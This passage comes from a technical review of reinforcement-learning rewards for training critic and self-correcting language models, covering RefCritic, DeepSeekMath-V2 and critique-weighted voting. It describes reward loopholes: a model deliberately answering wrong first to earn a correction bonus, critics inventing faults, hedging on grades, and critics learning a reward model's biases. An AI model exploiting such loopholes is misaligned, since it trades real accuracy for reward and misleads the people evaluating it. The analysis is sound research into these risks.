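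Both SFT and rewarding only the final answer increased repairs and spoiled answers together, so the two cancelled out. The four-outcome reward mostly increased repairs. The separate model in the last row reads the question and the candidate answers and reasons briefly before choosing. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points but almost tripled spoiled answers, so the version with the best final score is not the one that best resists misleading criticism.

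The small penalty for leaving a wrong answer uncorrected needs careful tuning. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.5% to 5.1%, but raising it to 0.4 led to far fewer repairs and made more correct answers wrong, because the model changed its answers without good reason.

This reward also has a loophole that doesn't exist when the critic and solver are separate models. A model that answers wrongly on purpose and then corrects itself earns 1.0, while one that is right both times earns 0.6. Xu and colleagues apply the training mainly to the second answer, which limits the incentive to do this. First-answer accuracy fell slightly in the 4B model (from 39.2% to 37.9%) and rose slightly in the 9B model, so the models show little sign of having exploited the loophole.

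### Checking whether the faults are real

None of these rewards depends on whether the faults in a critique exist. Shao and colleagues added such a check to the critic in DeepSeekMath-V2, which grades proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They first rewarded it for being close to the experts' grade:

grade reward = 1 − |critic's grade − experts' grade|.

To stop the critic from inventing flaws to support the right grade, the researchers had experts rate a set of critiques for whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade, and trained a second model to predict these ratings. The critic's reward became

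format × grade reward × rating from the second model,

where the format term is 1 if the critique has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied together, the right grade with an entirely invented fault now earns 0. A critique that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 but reports a real fault earns 0.5.

With the check, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The ratings come from the same second model that supplied the reward, so part of the rise could reflect critiques that score higher with this model without being more truthful. Only new ratings by experts could show whether that happened.

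The design has two other weaknesses. The second model checks only the faults that the critic reports, so a fault it misses affects the reward only through the grade. The grade reward also favours hedging. If a critic assigns equal probability to all three grades, its expected reward is 0.67 for answering 0.5, but only 0.5 for answering 0 or 1.

Shao and colleagues used the critic to train a model that writes a proof and then assesses it. The reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof's grade and 0.24 to the quality of the self-assessment. A proof graded zero therefore earns 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately, and nothing if the model claims it is complete. Expert graders judged that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result shows that the critic was good enough to train a strong solver, but it doesn't measure how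 many errors the critic misses.

### Cost and labels compared with supervised training

RL needs much more computation than SFT. RefCritic's supervised stage used about 10,000 critiques, while its RL stages used about 920,000 (900 steps, with 128 answers per step and 8 critiques per answer). In the last 300 steps, the solver also wrote up to 8 refinements for each critique, or up to about 2.5 million refinements. Rewarding only verdicts at first avoids most of this computation, because checking a verdict requires no refinement.

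RL needs simpler labels, such as an answer key or a set of tests, but most of these systems also used example critiques. Yang, Guo and colleagues found it hard to improve a base model with RL when it had no prior training in critiquing, and Yang, Wang and colleagues started with 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5. A small set seems to be enough to start with.

*Critique to Verify* also compares critics trained by SFT and RL with a model trained by CFT. A solver wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem. The critic judged each answer several times, and the share of favourable verdicts determined the answer's weight in a vote. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the final answer was correct.

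| Critic used to weight the vote | 1.5B solver | 7B solver |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after CFT | 55.6 | 61.7 |
| Critic after SFT | 55.5 | 62.2 |
| Critic after SFT and RL | 58.2 | 63.0 |

The CFT model's verdicts added nothing to a plain vote, in line with its failure to improve its own answers by critiquing them. But this test can miss skill at detecting errors, because a critic helps only on problems where the most common answer is wrong and a less common one is right. There is also no result for the same model before CFT. RL had a clear advantage over SFT for the smaller critic and a slight one for the larger critic.

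### Work without an answer key

An answer key can mislead a critic's training even in mathematics, because many solutions with the right final answer contain a wrong step. If the labels come from the key, a critic gets no reward for rejecting these solutions, so it learns to approve faulty reasoning. Answer keys are no use for proofs, which Tang, Xiang and colleagues removed from RefCritic's training data. Xu and colleagues likewise limit their method to questions with a definite answer.

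One substitute is a model that scores the work, like the one trained on human rankings for CriticGPT. Xi and colleagues used a reward model to score summaries of news articles, and rewarded their critic more the closer its own scores came to the reward model's. The average gap between the two fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. On the reward model's scale, summaries scored 19.7 without a critic, 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with the trained one. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so a critic that learned its biases would look just as successful as one that learned to recognise good summaries.

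Shao and colleagues began with expert grades for proofs and later moved to automatic labels. The critic analyses each new proof many times. Whenever it reports a fault, the second model checks the report several times, and a majority of those checks must confirm it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest grade pass this check, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis finds a confirmed fault, the proof is labelled complete. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human grading entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts.

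But if the critic lacks the knowledge to recognise an error, all the analyses can miss it. The flawed proof then enters the training data labelled as complete, and training rewards the next critic for accepting the error.
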